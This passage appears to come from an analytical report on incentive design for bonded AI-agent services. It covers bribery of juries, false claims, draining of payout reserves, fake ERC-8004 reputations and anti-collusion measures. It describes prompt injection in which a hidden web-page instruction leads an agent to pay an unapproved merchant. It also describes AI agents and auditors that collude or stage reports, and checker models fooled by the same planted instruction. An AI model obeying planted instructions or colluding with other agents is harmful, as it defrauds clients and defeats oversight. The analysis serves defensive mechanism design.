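A right of appeal can make an otherwise free bribe expensive. Suppose an independent arbitrator can review the panel's verdict, and jurors earn their $6 only if their votes match the arbitrator's decision. A provider that expects to lose the appeal would then have to offer each juror more than $6 to win all 15 votes. At $7 each, it would pay $105 and also lose its bond. But an arbitrator who charges $200 is too expensive for a dispute over a $40 loss, and the system again depends on one person whom the provider might bribe.

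Appeals are a weaker defence if each one goes to another panel of the same kind. Buterin explains that if an attacker visibly pays to win a later round, jurors in earlier rounds have a reason to cooperate, because they expect the later panel to reward them for it. Corrupting thousands of rounds then costs little more than corrupting one. Appeals are also expensive for honest clients. If panels of 3, 7, 15 and 31 jurors hear a case in turn, the jurors' fees alone come to $336 at $6 per juror.

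Enlarging the panel can make bribery cheaper. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* shows this for blockchain miners, each of whom has little effect on whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage. The same reasoning can apply to jurors. Suppose a corrupt verdict would cost the jurors a total of $300 in future business, shared equally. A sole juror would want at least $300 to vote dishonestly. With 15 jurors, each stands to lose $20, and if the others are equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the case about 21% of the time. Each juror would therefore accept a little over $4, or about $63 for the whole panel. With 101 jurors, the total falls to about $24.

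Buterin (2015) adds in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that many such systems resist attackers up to a certain size but can be exploited by larger ones. So the largest bribe a panel can withstand should limit the value of the cases it decides.

### False claims and provoked breaches

Clients can also cheat by making false claims. Most false claims become unprofitable if claimants must post a bond that they lose when a claim fails, but some people will accept the loss. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) analyses attackers who accept losses to reduce other participants' income and drive them out.

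For example, a rival could hire the clinic's provider for 100 small orders and file a false claim on each. If the claimant's bond is $30 and answering a claim costs the provider $50 in staff time, the rival loses $3,000 in bonds. The provider receives those bonds, as it would under Hua and colleagues' rules, but still loses $2,000. If the provider gives up and the rival takes over 1,000 orders at a profit of $10 each, the attack is profitable. A claimant's bond of $50 would cover the provider's costs.

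However, a high bond also discourages honest victims from filing claims, because adjudicators reject some valid ones. In Hua and colleagues' tests of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on customer-service tasks, the program detected 19.2% of the runs with violations. If genuine claims succeeded at that rate and paid $300, an honest client would expect to lose money by filing a claim if the bond exceeded about $71. Only a bond between $50 and $71 would protect the provider from harassment without discouraging such clients. With the updated harness, which detected 57.6%, the upper limit rises to about $408, so better evidence leaves more room to set a bond that discourages harassment but not honest claims.

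Even an affordable bond may deter a client that is short of cash or can't judge its chances. The adjudicator could return the bond when a reasonable claim fails, but it would then have to decide whether each failed claim was reasonable. Some systems require a bond from the accused instead. On Tangle, a network whose operators stake money behind the services they run, an operator must post a bond to contest a proposed slashing, but an administrator who contests it posts none. Tangle also allows at most 32 pending slashings against each operator by default, which limits how much anyone can harass an operator with proposals.

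A client can also cause a real breach and collect the payout, for example by hiding an instruction in a web page that leads the agent to pay an unapproved merchant. Hua and colleagues count this as a valid claim. In their AgentDojo tests on GLM-4.7-Flash, 251 of 949 combinations of task and attack produced a successful attack in which the program detected a breach. At that rate, a client who received $300 for each detected breach would make about $79 per attempt, before paying for the session. The provider would have a strong reason to make its agent harder to manipulate, but the payouts might bankrupt it before it could do so.

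If provoked breaches were excluded from payouts, an adjudicator would have to find out who planted the instruction, and providers could blame their clients for ordinary failures. Moonbeam's cap on payouts works better because a client gains nothing by provoking a harmless breach if the payout can't exceed the damage.

### Draining the reserve

A provider can also file claims against its own agent. Hua and colleagues' system pays claims on the shared reserve in the order they are filed. A provider that knows how to make its agent break the promise can open sessions as its own client, file claims and move the reserve into its own wallet.

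In the earlier example, the reserve is $3,000 and the payout is $300, so ten claims would empty it. The provider could overcharge real clients and file its ten claims the same day. The clinic might not discover the overcharge until its bank statement arrives. If it then proved its claim, it would get its bond back but receive the $300 only if someone added money to the reserve. Clients can check the reserve on the blockchain before a session starts, but the provider can empty it afterwards.

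One answer is to lock money separately for each job. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion describes a companion proposal that does this and checks at payout that the money is still there. A provider with 100 open jobs would have to lock up $30,000 instead of $3,000. If locking up a dollar costs one cent, the capital cost per job rises from 30 cents to $3, almost a third of the $10 profit on a glove order.

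Destroying part of every payout is cheaper. If the contract destroyed 20%, draining the reserve would cost the provider $600, but real victims would also lose a fifth of their compensation. The contract could instead hold all claims for 30 days and then divide the reserve among them. The provider would then gain nothing by filing first, but it could still file 90 fake claims and leave the clinic with about a ninetieth of the reserve.

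Hua and colleagues describe draining the reserve as a "one-shot attack" that ruins the provider's reputation, since everyone can see that it is empty. This deters a provider only if a good reputation is hard to replace.

### Fake reputations

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how easily agents can acquire a reputation under ERC-8004, the proposed standard for finding and trusting agents. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to May 13, and describe their study as the first empirical one across several blockchains. They studied ratings and identities but not bonds. The standard also has a validation registry for independent checks of agents' work, but they found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks.

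| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

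Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents, and 53% had no link to a description file. The counts of agents with services rely on what their owners declared, so even fewer may have worked.

The rating system has almost no protection against false reviews. An agent's owner can't rate it from the registered address but can from a new one. Scores can be almost any number, and the registry's standard summary averages them. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even if the registry limited scores to 100, the typical agent on each network could pass an average of 90 with one more perfect rating. That rating would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base, while the median agent in the payment data had received 70 cents.

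At least 98.7% of the ratings on each network came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent anyone the type of digital-dollar payment used by x402, a payment system for agents.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when the same source had first funded their accounts. Some of these reviewers may be independent, since strangers can share a source, for example if a platform pays its new users' fees. But the largest groups also gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation. Among agents that also had other reviewers, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

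A later, second-hand figure also suggests little checking. Moonbeam reports that a participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion counted twelve resolution requests across 96,475 registered agents. Moonbeam concludes that people skip checks when they are optional. But if most of those agents were also placeholders, there may have been little work to check.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of money, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They also suggest that reviewers post a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. A stake would discourage fake reviews, but it would also discourage reviews from honest clients who have nothing to gain by writing them.

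A provider can hire itself, so evidence of payment is weaker than it seems. If it pays its own agent $10 through a second address and the platform charges 2%, the fake transaction costs 20 cents plus network fees. AgentBond's developer proposes to base reputation on completed jobs and forfeited bonds, which he calls facts rather than ratings. A provider could fake completed jobs in the same way, using a third address as the evaluator. Giving more weight to larger payments doesn't help much if the money returns to the provider. A fee that rises with the payment helps more, but honest clients would have to pay it too.

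### Making conspirators report each other

Governments have long dealt with companies that conspire to fix prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts methods of combating collusion into five groups: sanctions, rewards for those who confess or report, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance. It also proposes equivalents for AI agents.

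Leniency programmes spare the first conspirator to confess, so each member of a cartel must worry that another will confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Rewarding auditors for reporting bribes could help expose a dishonest provider. Suppose the provider makes $40 by overcharging on each order and pays the auditor $15 to approve it. An auditor that expects to check 100 orders would earn $1,500 by staying silent. Reporting would pay more if the auditor received $1,600 from the provider's $2,000 bond and was promised that it wouldn't lose its own bond.

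But the provider and auditor could plan the report together. When the auditor reports, the provider loses $2,000 and the auditor gains $1,600, so the pair loses only $400. Ten overcharged orders would earn them that much, so they would profit if they cheated on eleven or more before reporting. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might alternate between colluding and reporting in this way, and recommend paying more for early reports than for late ones.

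Rotating auditors also helps. If an auditor checks only ten orders before another takes over, its expected bribes are worth $150, so a $200 reward outweighs them. The pair would then lose $1,800 on a report, more than the $400 it could make from ten orders. However, the clinic has to pay each new auditor to learn its contract and suppliers.

Rewards for reporting attract false reports, so an accuser has to supply evidence. If the provider and auditor sign their messages, a signed offer of a bribe could serve as proof, much as emails do in cartel cases, but they could avoid leaving this evidence by making offers on an unsigned channel. The provider might also retaliate by refusing to work with an auditor that has reported someone before. Assigning auditors at random makes retaliation harder, as does hiding their identities from providers, but a hidden auditor is harder to hold responsible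 for careless work.

Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues rather than testing these measures. In the simulation, pricing programs colluded less as penalties for above-average prices increased, and collusion almost disappeared at high penalties. The penalty was part of the programs' training, so the result is weak evidence about an agent whose training is finished and whose provider holds the bond.

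### Checkers that share the agent's errors

Offering leniency to those who confess to a conspiracy works only if there is one. A checker built on the same language model as the agent may approve the agent's mistakes without colluding, because it makes the same mistakes. A hidden instruction that fools the agent may also fool the checker.

In *ERC-8033*, Parikh and Ross (2025) propose a standard for councils of agents that stake money and answer disputed questions. If every member runs the same model, the council may agree quickly and confidently on a wrong answer. An outsider would find it hard to tell this agreement from collusion. Idowu and colleagues note that shared training data or similar designs can make independent agents look coordinated.

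Using different models can reduce collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Keppo and colleagues in which more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less. Adding a different model as a second checker can also catch breaches that the first misses, even if the second is less accurate. Suppose a checker misses 10% of breaches. A second copy that makes the same errors would catch none of those. A weaker model that misses 25% of all breaches would reduce the share that both miss to 2.5% if its errors were independent of the first model's. If it missed half of the breaches that the first model missed, perhaps because the two learned from similar data, the share would be 5%.

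Adding a second model increases false alarms. If the first model wrongly flags 2% of honest orders and the second 5%, together they could flag as many as 7%. If every flag forfeited the bond, the largest bond that an honest provider would accept would fall from $333 to $125. The clinic could instead have a person review the orders that only one model flags, which would take staff time on perhaps one honest order in fourteen.
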